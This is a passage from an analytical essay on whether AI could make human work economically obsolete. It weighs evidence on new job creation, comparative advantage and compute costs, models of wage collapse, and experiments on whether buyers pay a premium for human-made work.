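George also relies on a failed forecast. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), Keynes predicted that living standards in advanced countries would be four to eight times as high within a hundred years, and that people might then share out the remaining work in "three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week". He also popularised the term "technological unemployment" for unemployment that arises when people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it, which he thought would be temporary.

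Friedman finds that Keynes correctly predicted the growth in output but was wrong about working hours. In 2015, American output per person was on course to reach eight times its 1929 level within the century. The average full-time working week fell from 69 hours in 1830 to 47 in 1930 and just under 39 in 1970, so Keynes's prediction of shorter hours continued an existing trend and looked reasonable for another forty years. The decline then stopped, and the average was still 38.5 hours in 2012.

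According to George, Keynes was wrong because people's wants keep growing. Keynes had considered this objection. He divided needs into absolute ones, such as food and warmth, which people can satisfy, and relative ones, which they satisfy only by having more than their neighbours. He admitted that relative needs might be insatiable. But growing wants can't easily explain why working hours fell for 140 years and then stopped falling in the 1970s, unless something about wants changed around then.

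Friedman's main explanation is inequality. Median family income grew by 2.8% a year from 1947 to 1973 but by only 0.3% a year over the next four decades, even though output per person kept rising. Average hourly pay for non-supervisory workers, in 2013 dollars, rose from $12.27 in 1947 to $21.23 in 1973, then fell to $20.13 by 2013. At the rate median income grew from 1947 to 2012, the typical family would be only about three and a half times better off after a century, which is below Keynes's range. So most people never became rich enough to make the choice Keynes expected. Friedman thinks habit and the wish to keep up with others also played a part.

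Whichever explanation is right, Keynes's mistake is weak evidence against economic obsolescence. He predicted that people would choose to work less because they had enough, whereas the pessimists fear that people will need to work but find no one willing to pay them.

### Job titles that did not exist in 1940

The best evidence that economies create new work is in *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024). When Americans fill in the census, they describe their jobs in their own words, and clerks sort the answers using an index of about 30,000 job titles. If the clerks keep finding a title that isn't in the index, their managers may add it. Autor and colleagues compared successive editions of the index and excluded titles that only reworded old ones. The 1950 edition added "tattooer", the 2000 edition "artificial intelligence specialist" and the 2010 edition "sommelier".

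Autor and colleagues estimate that roughly 60% of Americans employed in 2018 had jobs with titles that the Census Bureau added after 1940. The share was 74% for professionals and 46% for production workers. These figures are approximate because the bureau doesn't count how many people hold each title. If 30% of an occupation's titles were new, the researchers assumed that about 30% of its workers held them. A new title also often marks a speciality that has become common enough to list. The bureau added "sommelier" in 2010, for example, but sommeliers were serving wine long before then.

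A shift of this size, spread evenly over 78 years, would move about 0.8% of employment from old job titles to new ones each year. That pace was fast enough for the twentieth century. If AI took over tasks several times faster, new work might arrive too slowly for many people, even if they could do all of it better than machines.

Autor and colleagues also tested which inventions lead to new work. They compared the text of American patents since 1920 with descriptions of occupations. They counted a patent as augmentation if it resembled what an occupation produces, since the invention might make the product better or more varied, and as automation if it resembled the tasks the workers perform. For example, they counted a 1999 patent for strengthening fingernails as augmentation for manicurists and a 1976 patent for an automatic mail processor as automation for mail handlers.

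An occupation with 10% more exposure to augmentation patents gained new titles about 1.8% faster over a decade. Exposure to automation patents did not predict new titles once the researchers accounted for augmentation. Employment grew in occupations exposed to augmentation and shrank in those exposed to automation. To check whether the patents caused these changes, the researchers looked at the part of each flow of patents that came from breakthroughs two decades earlier, and reached the same conclusion.

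This supports part of George's case, because some technology does create work for people. But he can't assume AI will do so just because it is powerful, since the effect depends on whether people use it for augmentation or automation. Many occupations get plenty of both. Autor and colleagues also found signs that automation has reduced demand for workers more since 1980 than it did before, while augmentation has not raised demand any more than it used to. They warn that their measures are too rough for them to be sure of this.

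The people who benefit from new work have also changed. Between 1940 and 1980, much of it was factory and office work with middling pay. Since 1980, workers with degrees have mostly found new work in the professions, and those without degrees mainly in low-paid personal and health services. A former machine operator may find a job whose title did not exist when he was young but earn less than he used to.

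The 60% figure can't show how much of the new work went to people, because the census lists only jobs that people do. Nobody needed to sort junk mail from billions of emails a day in 1940, and software now does nearly all of that work, so it has added little to the census list. Autor and colleagues say it is "quite plausible" that automation creates new tasks for machines, but they had no way to measure those tasks. They have shown that a great deal of new human work appeared over those eight decades. If machines can do more over the next eight decades, a larger share of the new work may go to them instead of people.

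### The option that Andreessen left out

Marc Andreessen, who co-founded the firm where George is a partner, made the optimists' argument in a 2014 Twitter thread. He called the fear that robots will "eat all the jobs" a lump-of-labour fallacy and cited the economist Milton Friedman's view that human wants are infinite. He wrote that anyone who thinks this time is different must believe either that there won't be new wants and needs, or that there will be, but most people "won't be able to adapt" to the jobs that meet them.

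Like George, Andreessen leaves out a third possibility, that machines will meet the new wants more cheaply than people can, however well people adapt. He could say that his second option covers this, since people who lose to machines have in a sense failed to adapt. But he recommends education, free markets and a safety net. Education helps when workers lack a skill that employers want. If a machine can learn the same skill sooner and do the work for less, retraining only delays the problem.

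Andreessen's own thought experiment comes close to the third possibility. He imagined a world in which machines provide free housing, energy, health care, food and transport, with "zero jobs in those fields remaining". People would turn to culture, science, philosophy and exploration, and to new ways of seeking status. He accepted that machines might one day meet every material want, but he assumed that these other pursuits would be left to people. AI systems now solve research-level mathematics problems, so his list of human pursuits already needs some revision. People can enjoy mathematics even if a machine is better at it, but it is unclear whether anyone will pay them to do it.

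In Andreessen's imagined world, people don't need to be paid because everything they need is free. They could be economically obsolete and still live well, but this assumes that the machines' owners, or somebody else, will give the goods away.

Geoffrey Hinton stated the third possibility in a public conversation with Sanders at Georgetown University in November 2025. "The people that lose their jobs won't have jobs to go to," he said, according to Georgetown University's *What I Learned From Bernie Sanders and Geoffrey Hinton's Conversation on AI*. If AI becomes at least as smart as people, he argued, it will be able to do "any job they might do". According to McCourt School of Public Policy's *AI* (2025), he gave call centres as an early example, because cheaper and more capable AI is starting to replace low-paid, poorly trained staff there.

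Hinton's phrase "might do" covers every job a displaced worker could move to, including jobs that nobody has invented yet. He doesn't assume that the amount of work is fixed, and his argument would be the same if the amount grew a hundredfold. People who add up threatened jobs and call the total unemployment are committing the lump-of-labour fallacy, but Hinton isn't, so optimists need a different reply to him.

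Hinton's claim is conditional, and the evidence on freelance projects and household robots suggests that AI has not met the condition yet. He also concludes that AI will do work because it can, but an employer will choose the machine only if it costs less. Hinton is less certain than his critics sometimes imply. Fore reports that he expects AI to create some new jobs, though far fewer than it destroys. Fore also reports that he compared forecasting AI to driving in fog, where a driver can see clearly for 100 yards and nothing at 200. He thinks we can see a year or two ahead but have no idea what will happen in ten years.

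Hinton made a weaker argument about demand at the same event. According to Combs in *Bernie Sanders and 'godfather of AI' warn about unemployment*, he said technology billionaires hadn't absorbed that if workers don't get paid, "there will be nobody to buy their products". This is a real danger for companies that sell to ordinary households. But money that companies stop paying in wages goes to somebody else, such as their owners or customers, who can spend it. George uses this to argue that spending by newly rich people will create whole service industries. That spending will create jobs only if it goes to things that people make or do, and Hinton's main argument gives a reason to doubt that it will.

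### How much new work people would need

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo have a model that allows for both George's argument and Hinton's. As Autor and colleagues describe it, automation moves existing tasks from people to machines, which reduces demand for labour, but it also makes production cheaper, which raises demand for the tasks people still do. A second kind of innovation creates new tasks for people. Workers keep their place in the economy only if these new tasks make up for the ones lost to automation.

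Each side has to show how many of the new tasks people will do. Imagine an economy with 100 equally important tasks, of which people do 60. Each year machines take over two of the tasks people do, and two new tasks replace two old ones that machines were doing. If people do both new tasks, they always have 60. If they do one, they have one fewer task each year and none left after 60 years. If machines do both, people have none left after 30. New tasks appear at the same rate in all three cases, so we can't tell which case we are in just by showing that new work keeps appearing.

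Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that people start with an advantage in new tasks. This was reasonable for most of the past, because a person could often learn a new task in weeks, while engineers had to study it and design a machine before they could automate it. Until then, only people could do the work. An AI system that can follow written instructions for an unfamiliar task might greatly shorten that delay.

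If *n* new tasks appear each year and people keep each one for *T* years before machines take it over, people will have *n* × *T* tasks in the long run. In the steady case above, *n* is 2 and *T* is 30, which gives 60. If *T* falls to 3 years, people end up with 6 tasks, unless new ones start to appear ten times as fast. George could reply that cheap intelligence will speed up invention by that much. If he is right, people will have as much to do as before, though they will have to retrain every three years. If machines can do each new task as soon as it appears, *T* is zero and people will have no tasks, however large *n* is.

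In the model, when automation pushes workers out of old tasks, it also makes their labour cheaper, which gives inventors more reason to find new uses for that labour and less reason to automate further. In the version Acemoglu and Restrepo published in 2018, this can bring automation and the creation of new tasks back into balance. But because the effect depends on cheaper labour, workers could keep their tasks and still be paid less for them.

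## Whether comparative advantage protects wages

Even if machines could do every new task as soon as it appeared, employers might still hire people, because the machines might be more valuable doing other work. The best-known reply to the cost premise, *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* by the economics writer Noah Smith (2024), relies on this possibility. Smith grants that AI may become better than people at every task, but argues that most people may still have well-paid jobs, many of them much like the jobs of 2024.

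### Why the better worker may leave the job to someone else

Smith's argument rests on comparative advantage. A person has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less than others would by doing it, even if someone else does it better. Smith imagines a venture capitalist who types faster than any secretary but hires one anyway, because an hour spent typing is an hour not spent on deals. The secretary gives up much less by typing, and so has the comparative advantage.

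The venture capitalist can't do both jobs because there is only one of him. Anyone can run another copy of an AI, but each copy needs compute, the computing capacity AI systems run on, and the supply is limited at any moment. In another example from *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, a certain amount of compute can do $1,000 worth of doctoring or $2,000 worth of electrical engineering, while a human doctor does $200 worth in an hour. The AI is five times as good a doctor, but using it for an appointment means giving up $2,000 worth of engineering, so the AI does the engineering and the human sees the patient.

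How much an employer will pay a person depends on what else the machine could produce. Suppose an hour on a bank of chips can produce either $500 worth of research or ten lessons, and a person can give one lesson an hour. Each machine lesson then costs $50 in lost research. An employer who doesn't mind who teaches will pay a person up to $50 for a lesson, even though the machine teaches ten times as fast.

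Now suppose that companies build so many more data centres that the price of research falls to a tenth of what it was, and a compute-hour produces only $50 worth. A machine lesson then costs $5, so the person can earn at most $5 an hour. Her comparative advantage hasn't changed. If she could have done $10 worth of research in the same hour, her lesson used to cost $10 of research, compared with $50 for the machine's. Those figures are now $1 and $5. She should still be the one to teach, but for a tenth of the pay. If supervising her costs an employer $6 an hour, nobody will hire her even if she works for nothing.

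In general, let *V* be what a compute-hour is worth in its best other use, *k* the number of hours of a person's work it can do, and *m* the cost of employing her on top of her pay. She can earn at most *V*/*k* − *m* an hour. With *m* at $6, the example gives:

| Situation | *V* | *k* | Cost of a machine lesson | Highest wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute is scarce | $500 | 10 | $50 | $44 |
| Compute is plentiful | $50 | 10 | $5 | No job |
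| AI gets twice as good at research and teaching | $1,000 | 20 | $50 | $44 |
| AI gets twice as good at teaching only | $500 | 20 | $25 | $19 |

Better AI doesn't have to lower wages, as the third row shows. Wages fall when AI improves faster at the work people do than at its most valuable use, or when extra compute lowers the value of that use.

### Whether compute will stay scarce

Some readers told Smith that he had underestimated how cheap compute would get. He replied that no amount of compute could make comparative advantage irrelevant, because a richer society would want more from AI and the value of AI's best uses would keep rising "without limit".

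Smith is right that people keep a comparative advantage at any price of compute, but this doesn't guarantee a good wage, since the teacher on $5 an hour has one too. His claim about rising value is doubtful. More compute makes society richer, but wages depend on what one more hour of compute adds, and that can fall while the total rises. A hundred compute-hours at $50 each produce ten times as much as one at $500, yet the teacher still earns only $5 an hour. For Smith to be right, people would have to find valuable new uses for compute at least as fast as companies add it.

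Customers' wealth alone doesn't solve this problem. If a machine cuts hair as well as a barber for $5, customers will pay the barber $300 only if they want a human barber. That would be true even in the society Smith imagines, where income is $10 million per head and people wouldn't think twice about paying $300 for a haircut.

For now, compute is scarce. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* includes an October 2026 estimate that the memory shipped for AI chips through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million frontier agents at once. If each agent worked around the clock and did as much in an hour as a person, together they would supply the hours of about 140 million to 720 million people working 40-hour weeks. That would be a very large addition to the world's roughly 3.6 billion workers, but not enough to replace them. However, the same chips could run billions of agents on efficient open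 models, so the shortage applies mainly to the best systems.

Price trends give Smith's argument less support. Epoch AI finds that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. The price of renting compute already includes what its owner could earn by renting it to someone else, so the cost of AI performance is close to the number his argument depends on. If a $50 machine lesson got cheaper at that rate, it would cost less than $4 after a year. But teaching may well get cheaper much more slowly than solving test questions.

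The trend could also slow. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) point out in *Discussion* that the quality-adjusted price of ordinary processors fell by 48% a year from 1994 to 2004 but by only 8% a year from 2008 to 2013. The kinds of chips used for AI kept improving for longer, but they face the same physical limits. Better algorithms can make up for slower progress in chips until the algorithms reach their own limits.

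Smith's argument also depends on the shortage being specific to AI. If electricity were the only thing holding AI back, AI's owners could outbid households for it, and Smith accepts that people might then be unable to afford fuel or even food. He thinks chip factories are the tighter limit. By a rule of thumb called Rock's Law, the cost of building one doubles every four years, and a shortage of them would not leave people hungry. When he reposted the essay in 2026, he added that many readers thought he had promised good jobs whatever happened, but that he had only called them possible. He now reads the essay partly as a case for laws to stop data centres from taking too much land and energy.

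### When AI can do everything and compute keeps growing

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo works out where wages would end up if AGI could do every kind of work with some finite amount of compute and the supply of compute grew without end.

He distinguishes bottleneck work from supplementary work. An economy can't keep growing without more bottleneck work, unless the price of that work rises without limit. His examples include producing food and energy, moving goods, doing science and keeping order. Supplementary work is valuable, but the economy can grow without any more of it. He suggests crafts, literature, hospitality and perhaps academic economics as examples.

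In Restrepo's model, AI eventually does all kinds of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it too. In Smith's example, comparative advantage leaves medicine to people, but the example assumes fixed dollar values, which would change in a growing economy. If AI did only engineering while compute multiplied, the amount of engineering per doctor's appointment would keep rising. Extra engineering would lose value and extra appointments would gain value until moving some compute into medicine became profitable. Restrepo compares this to trade between a very large country and a small one, where the large country makes both goods and its costs set their prices.

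Human doctors can go on working in such an economy, but each earns only the cost of the compute that could replace her. If replicating an hour of her work takes $30 of compute, she earns $30 an hour. Someone who can do several jobs earns the most in the one that takes the most compute to replicate. People in supplementary jobs that haven't been automated earn less than their replacement would cost, since otherwise employers would automate those jobs too.

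Let *H* be the compute needed to replicate everyone's work and *Q* the compute that machines have. Once AI does every kind of work, output is proportional to *H* + *Q*, and the labour share, the part of total income paid to people for their work, is *H*/(*H* + *Q*). That is 50% when *Q* equals *H*, and 1% when *Q* is 99 times *H*. The share tends to zero as *Q* grows, but people's pay doesn't have to fall. If people earn $100 in total when *Q* equals *H*, the whole economy produces $200. When *Q* is 99 times *H*, they still earn $100 and the economy produces $10,000.

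On Restrepo's figures, this is a long way off. He estimates that the world's computers perform about 10²¹ operations a second and a human brain 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. At the lower figure, eight billion brains perform 8 × 10²⁵ operations a second, so machine compute would have to grow about eight-million-fold, or double 23 times, before the labour share fell to 1%. But copying a person's work may take much less computing than her brain does. For example, a pocket calculator can do the job of a person employed to do arithmetic with a tiny fraction of the computing her brain does.

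Restrepo also concludes that total wages would be no lower than in an economy without AI. If they were lower, some workers could set up a zone without AI, produce things as they did before, and earn their old wages. In an efficient economy nobody can gain by such a move, so wages outside the zone must be at least as high.

This guarantee covers the total, not each person's wage. A surgeon might earn $300 an hour because few people can operate. If software becomes able to perform surgery using $40 worth of compute an hour, her pay falls to $40 at once. If the software has existed for years but costs $500 an hour to run, her pay starts to fall only when cheaper compute brings that cost below $300, and then it falls gradually. Restrepo therefore expects sudden losses where progress depends on new abilities and smoother changes where it depends on more compute.

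The workers in the zone would also need land, materials and energy, and would have to compete with AI companies for them. Restrepo admits that his proof fails if these are scarce. He adds that wages and land income combined would still rise, though this would do little for people who rent, since they receive no income from land.

Thompson and colleagues object that workers today start from a partly automated economy, not from one without automation. They consider it "much less assured" that workers would gain by moving from there to full automation.

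### How wages can rise and then collapse

The economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh studied this transition in 2024. To illustrate the mechanism, suppose a factory's product takes one hour of work, spread evenly over 100 tasks. The factory has 100 workers, who can do every task, and 300 machines, which are as fast as people but can do only the automated tasks.

| Tasks automated | Products per hour | Products added by one more worker |
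|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 |
| 50 | 200 | 2 |
| 70 | 333 | 3.3 |
| 80 | 400 | 1 |
| 100 | 400 | 1 |

In a competitive market, pay depends on how much one more worker adds to output. As long as machines can do fewer than 75 of the tasks, the factory has machines to spare and is short of people, so automating another task raises pay. Above 75, the factory is short of machines, so some workers have to do automated tasks, and one more worker adds exactly as much as one more machine.

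Restrepo's guarantee holds in this factory, since a worker adds as much in the last row as in the first. But pay would fall by about 70% between the third row and the last, which is the kind of loss Thompson and colleagues have in mind. With 900 machines, pay would keep rising until 90 tasks were automated, reaching ten times its starting level. So wages can grow for a long time if the number of machines grows quickly and there are still essential tasks they can't do.

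Smith recommends Korinek and Suh's paper in the repost of *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. He takes it to show that wages would collapse suddenly but not completely when machines took over the last tasks, a much gloomier outcome than his title suggests. It is unclear how far wages would fall. Korinek and Suh calculated that wages would settle at a low level, but the economist Philip Trammell objects that this result depends on which part of their formula they hold constant. He reports that Korinek agreed their choice had no particular justification.

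### Land, energy and the floor under wages

Matthew Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, written for Epoch AI, argues that wages could fall too low to live on. He treats AGI as a vast increase in the number of workers, and uses a standard formula for an economy's output:

*Y* = *A* × *L*^*a* × *K*^*b* × *W*^*c*, where *a* + *b* + *c* = 1

*L* is the number of workers, human or artificial, *K* is capital such as machines and buildings, *W* is land, and *A* is the level of technology. The wage is what one more worker adds to *Y*. If *L* and *K* both grow *n* times while land and technology stay the same, the wage is multiplied by *n*^(−*c*), because each worker has less land to work with.

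How much this matters depends on *c*, which in this formula is also the share of income paid for land. If workers and capital grow a thousandfold and *c* is 0.05, wages fall by 29%, which a 41% improvement in technology would offset. If *c* is 0.3, wages fall by 87%, and technology would have to become eight times as productive to offset that. Trammell notes that natural resources take a relatively small share of output today, which suggests a low *c* and a weak effect. But he limits this judgement to conditions not too far from today's, and an economy with a thousand times as many workers would be very different. If nothing can replace land, its share of income rises as everything else multiplies.

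Barnett expects new technology to hold wages up for years, perhaps well after AGI arrives. But he says it can't do so forever, since productivity growth of even 1% a year would multiply output per unit of input by about 10¹²⁹ in 30,000 years. This argument is convincing about the very distant future, but it gives no reason to expect wages to fall this century. Yet he puts the chance that wages fall below subsistence at one in three within 20 years, and at two in three within 100. He bases the 20-year estimate on the possibility that companies will add artificial workers much faster than anyone can build factories, roads and railways for them to use, though he concedes that AGI might speed up the building as well.

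In an economy of human workers, wages can't stay below subsistence, because some workers die and the scarcity of those who remain raises wages. AGIs that run on less energy than a person needs would remove that floor. They could keep working for wages too low to feed a person, much as tractors kept working when a horse's work no longer covered its feed. Barnett stresses that this is consistent with comparative advantage, since one can always "create" a job for somebody who will take an arbitrarily low wage.

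Trammell agrees that such a collapse is possible but thinks people often reach that conclusion too quickly. They ask why anyone would hire them when a robot can do the same work for the price of a kilowatt-hour of electricity. He answers that if the economy can expand everything it needs in proportion, a kilowatt-hour becomes very valuable, so the robot isn't cheap to run and wages needn't fall. He adds that wages could fall even without scarce land. If an investor can earn more from servers that need no tailors than from sewing machines for tailors, the investor will buy the servers, and the tailors will have worse tools and lower pay. Barnett commented that Trammell's conditions for falling wages were almost exactly his own, so the two seem to differ mainly over how likely those conditions are.

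Barnett's forecast is about wages, and he does not predict starvation. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *Life after work*, a later essay for Mechanize, that most people would live better while their wages collapsed, because people also have income from investments. Mechanize is a company with a commercial interest in automation. How many people would have enough investment income depends on who owns the machines.

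### The cost and risk of involving people

David Duvenaud accepts that people would in principle be employable at some wage, but he doubts that companies would bother to hire them. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he argued that hiring and managing people takes effort and that people make mistakes. He said companies don't want to hire 12-year-olds, even for a dollar an hour. He thinks that letting a human surgeon operate will one day look as irresponsible as handing the scalpel to a child visiting a parent's workplace.

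The comparison with children is imperfect, since the law keeps them out of work largely for their own protection. But his point about mistakes is important, because pay can't fall below zero to compensate for them. Suppose a person checks invoices, and a machine could do the same work for $50 an hour. If her chance of making a $20,000 mistake in any hour is 0.1 percentage points higher than the machine's, the extra risk costs her employer $20 an hour, and she can still earn up to $30. If it is 1 percentage point higher, the extra risk costs $200 an hour, and the machine would be cheaper even if she worked for free. A legal minimum wage has a similar effect, because it rules out jobs that would pay less than the minimum.

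Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Duvenaud, added that companies will redesign factories and offices around machines. A person in an office where AI systems exchange hundreds of messages a minute would slow the work down. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a direct reply to Smith, argues more generally that the theory's simplifying assumptions break down when AI is strong enough. In the textbook example, a venture capitalist loses nothing by handing his letters to a secretary, but he would lose a great deal if he had to stop and wait for each one.

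These costs could also fall. AI might organise people's work and catch their errors for much less than a human manager costs, which would lower *m* and make more people worth hiring. That would help in work where mistakes are easy to notice and cheap to correct, such as gardening, but it would do little for surgeons.

### Work that machines might not take over

Wages would be safest if there were essential work that machines could never do. In *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), Marc Bara proposes that some physical work is of this kind. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed that tasks people find easy, such as walking or picking up a cup, often take machines far more computing than tasks people find hard, such as logic. Bara splits the economy in Restrepo's model into cognitive and physical work, and assumes that machines can't do some essential physical tasks, however much compute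 they have. If physical work has a weight of 40% in his production formula, workers keep 40% of all income however large the economy grows, so their total pay grows with it.

Bara presents this as dropping an assumption that all tasks cost the same to automate, but Restrepo already lets the cost differ from task to task. The important change is from a finite cost to an infinite one. If the cost is only very high, the labour share still eventually falls to zero, as Bara acknowledges, unless the supply of compute stops growing first. An infinite cost is hard to believe, because a human body climbs ladders and changes bed sheets on roughly 100 watts. A very high cost is quite plausible and might be enough to protect the wages of most people alive today. A 40-year-old electrician, for example, only needs her trade to last about another 25 years.

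Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that the scarce human contribution is checking what machines produce. In their account, the cost of having a machine do a task is falling fast, while the cost of checking the result depends on human time and experience. As machines produce more, there is more to check. Suppose a lawyer can check 20 machine-written contracts an hour, and her approval makes each worth $30 more to the client. She can then earn up to $600 an hour, far more than she could by writing contracts herself.

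AI doesn't seem able to do this checking yet, since the Center for AI Safety's AI judge was far too lenient on freelance projects. Catalini and colleagues expect AI checkers to miss the same errors as the systems they check, and so give false confidence. But the lawyer's $600 depends on clients having no cheaper check they trust. If an AI checker at $1 a contract becomes good enough, the most she can earn from checking drops to $20 an hour.

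Catalini and colleagues don't expect the checking jobs to last if left to the market. Companies are automating the routine work that beginners learn from, so fewer people will become experts. When experts correct a machine's mistakes, they produce data used to train later machines. And a company may do better by releasing unchecked work, because it gets the savings while other people bear much of the risk. Human checking would then be badly needed but poorly paid. Their remedies include making companies liable for the harm their systems do, which would give them a reason to pay for checking.

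### When people keep a living wage

People can live on their wages as long as *V*/*k* − *m* stays above *s*, the hourly living wage. This can happen in two ways.

In the first, machines can do everything, but replacing a person stays expensive. Chips have to remain scarce relative to their valuable uses, and the work people do has to take a lot of compute to copy. Employers also have to find people cheap to manage and safe to rely on. *s* must not rise either, and data centres could push it up by bidding for farmland and electricity. A worker whose ceiling holds at $20 an hour still can't cover rent and food if they come to cost her $25 for each hour she works. Smith's proposed limits on data centres would help by keeping compute scarce and leaving more land and energy for people, though everybody would then have less of what AI can produce.

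The second way requires some essential work that machines can't do at any price, such as Bara's physical tasks or checks that only a person can make. Wages could then rise with the economy for as long as such work lasted. The work would also have to employ many people. If a million jobs remained and a billion people could do them, competition would keep the pay low.

Comparative advantage doesn't secure any of these conditions. It guarantees that two parties who specialise and trade can both end up better off than if each had worked alone. *Why I'm worried about job loss* points out that people could keep their comparative advantage in a few remaining tasks while earning a fraction of today's wages. The teacher who earns $5 for a lesson has gained from trade, since she would otherwise have earned less, but she still can't pay her rent.

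## Work that people want done by people

The teacher can charge only $5 for a lesson because her customers don't mind whether a person or a machine gives it. If they preferred a person, she could charge more. Suppose parents would pay $30 extra for a human teacher. With machine lessons at $5, she could charge up to $35 for an hour's lesson and earn up to $29 after the $6 in costs for employing her. Without the extra $30, nobody would hire her. The premise about buyers is that too few people will pay extra like this.

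### Wanting the result or wanting the person

Most people who pay for a tax return want it to be correct and don't care who adds up the figures. People who buy tickets for a marathon want to see runners, though a motorcycle would cover the course faster. A rough test is whether the buyer would feel cheated on learning that a machine had done the work equally well. In *AI and the Economics of the Human Touch*, an essay for the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, the economist Adam Ozimek gives the example of a $2 million Picasso whose owner felt cheated in 2008 when it turned out to be a forgery, although it looked just like the real thing.

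Sport and live performance are clearly work that people want done by people. So are a priest's visit to a dying parishioner and some care, because the patient wants another person's attention. Many jobs include only some work of this kind. A nurse comforts patients but also changes drips, and few patients would object if a machine changed the drips.

People may also want a person to make certain decisions, such as sentencing a defendant or switching off life support, because someone has to answer for them. Daniel Susskind, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, calls these the "moral limits" on what machines should do. But such work may employ few people. If a radiologist needs ten minutes to read a scan and two minutes to confirm a machine's reading, a hospital that requires her signature needs only a fifth as many radiologists.

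### Chess after Deep Blue

In May 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, 3½ to 2½. About a decade later, no person could compete with the best programs, and now a free program on a phone can beat any grandmaster.

People did not lose interest in chess when programs became better at it. The website Chess.com passed 100 million accounts in December 2022 and 200 million in 2025, though many accounts are idle. Programs play each other in their own tournaments, at a much higher standard, and hardly anyone watches. Broadcasters make human games more exciting by using programs to show viewers who is winning. But players now use programs to find the best move in a position, so machines have taken over the work that people valued for its result, though not the contest itself.

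Very few chess players make a living from playing. Magnus Carlsen won $1,455,276 in prizes in 2025, according to BB.LV's *How much did Magnus Carlsen earn* (2026), and only two other players won at least half as much. The tenth player on Sports Digest's list of top earners made about $360,000. Nikita Vitiugov, England's top-ranked player, has more or less given up professional chess because playing at a rating below 2700 "is not profitable", World Chess reports. Only a few dozen of the world's roughly 2,000 grandmasters are rated above 2700. Maurice Ashley, a grandmaster, earns his income from coaching, books, lectures and commentary. "You can't make a living if you only play," he says in The Chess Drum's *Can you make a living playing chess?* (2019).

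Few people live on chess prizes, but computers didn't cause this, since few did before 1997 either. One game can entertain millions of viewers, so a larger audience makes the best players richer without creating many more jobs. Coaching employs more people because a coach can teach only a few pupils at once. Ashley calls coaching his most consistent source of income, even though his pupils could get better moves from their phones.

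Ozimek points out that Edwin Votey invented the player piano in 1895, yet bars and hotels still hire pianists, and more than 200,000 Americans work as musicians or composers, the most since at least 1850. A reader replied that the population has grown over four and a half times since 1900, but the number of musicians only two and a half times. Demand for live music survived recording, but it didn't grow fast enough to stop musicians from falling by almost half as a share of the population, even as the country became many times richer.

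### What a label changes

Experiments can separate the value of a work from the value of knowing that a person made it. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies in which 6,282 participants described an emotional experience and received a sympathetic reply written by AI. Participants who were told that a person had written the reply found it more empathic and supportive than the others did.

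The gap in ratings between the human and AI labels was modest. *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)* (Zhao, 2025) reports a Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, of 0.34 in the original study and 0.47 in a repeat with 272 people. If ratings follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.34 means that a random reader who sees the human label gives a higher rating than a random reader who sees the AI label about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if the label had no effect. Some participants cared more than this suggests. Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection* reports that they were willing to wait days or weeks for a person's reply when a chatbot would have answered at once.

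People often prefer AI-made work when they aren't told who made it. In *Beauty Is Human*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) analysed an online test in which 11,123 people judged whether a person or AI had made each of 50 pictures. The median participant got 60% right, and the two pictures most often chosen as favourites were both AI-made. People were 22 percentage points more likely to say a picture was made by a person if it was their favourite. Even among those with the lowest opinion of AI art, 47% of favourites were AI-made. Chen and colleagues also reanalysed a separate poetry experiment, in which 230 readers rated AI poems above human ones.

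*What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* used answers to patients' questions and varied the real author and the stated author separately. Readers found the chatbot's answers more empathic than the doctors' (*d* = 0.56), but they also preferred any answer they believed a doctor had written. Chatbot answers under a doctor's name received the highest ratings. A dishonest seller can therefore do best by passing off machine work as human. The premium for human work will support human workers only if customers can check who did the work, which is easy at a concert and hard with an e-book.

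Machines can also tailor their work to each customer, which a novelist can't do for every reader. In *Empathy Toward Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Experiences and the Role of Transparency*, readers felt more empathy for stories by people than for stories by ChatGPT, and the gap was larger when they knew who wrote each story (*d* = 0.60) than when they didn't (*d* = 0.24). But when ChatGPT based its story on one the reader had told, readers felt more empathy for the AI story if they didn't know who wrote it (*d* = 0.47), and about the same for both if they did.

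### When people have to pay

Ratings and stated intentions don't require people to spend money. In *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for creative work by a person. *Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested this with real money. Participants designed simple computer games with the help of an AI that wrote the code, while AI alone designed and coded others. Other participants could pay up to a dollar to play one of these games for at least a minute instead of a plain version. Across three studies with 1,025 people, the games made by AI alone did better than those designed by people. In the first study, players would pay an average of 47 cents for an AI game and 37 cents for one designed by a person. Professional designers and other creative workers also did worse than the AI, but by a smaller margin. Both amateurs and professionals had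 expected to beat it.

Telling players whether a person or an AI had designed a game made almost no difference. They would pay 6.8 cents more for AI games than for games designed by people when they didn't have this information, and 6.0 cents more when they did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They were also no more generous when they learned that their money would go to the designer.

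This result weakens the hope that a "made by humans" label will save creative jobs, but it may not extend to a concert or a hand-thrown pot. AI wrote the code for every game, so players were only choosing between AI-coded games with a human designer and those without one. They never met the designer, and a minute of play gave them little reason to care about that person's role.

The economist Alex Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, describes an experiment he ran with Graelin Mandel in which people bid for art prints, some with many copies and some with only one. Bidders valued a human-made print 44% more when it was the only copy, and an AI-made print 21% more. They seemed to feel that AI could always make another. This suggests that people buy human work partly to own something others can't have. If so, millions of workers will find it hard to sell that exclusivity to everyone.

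### Choosing a machine for company

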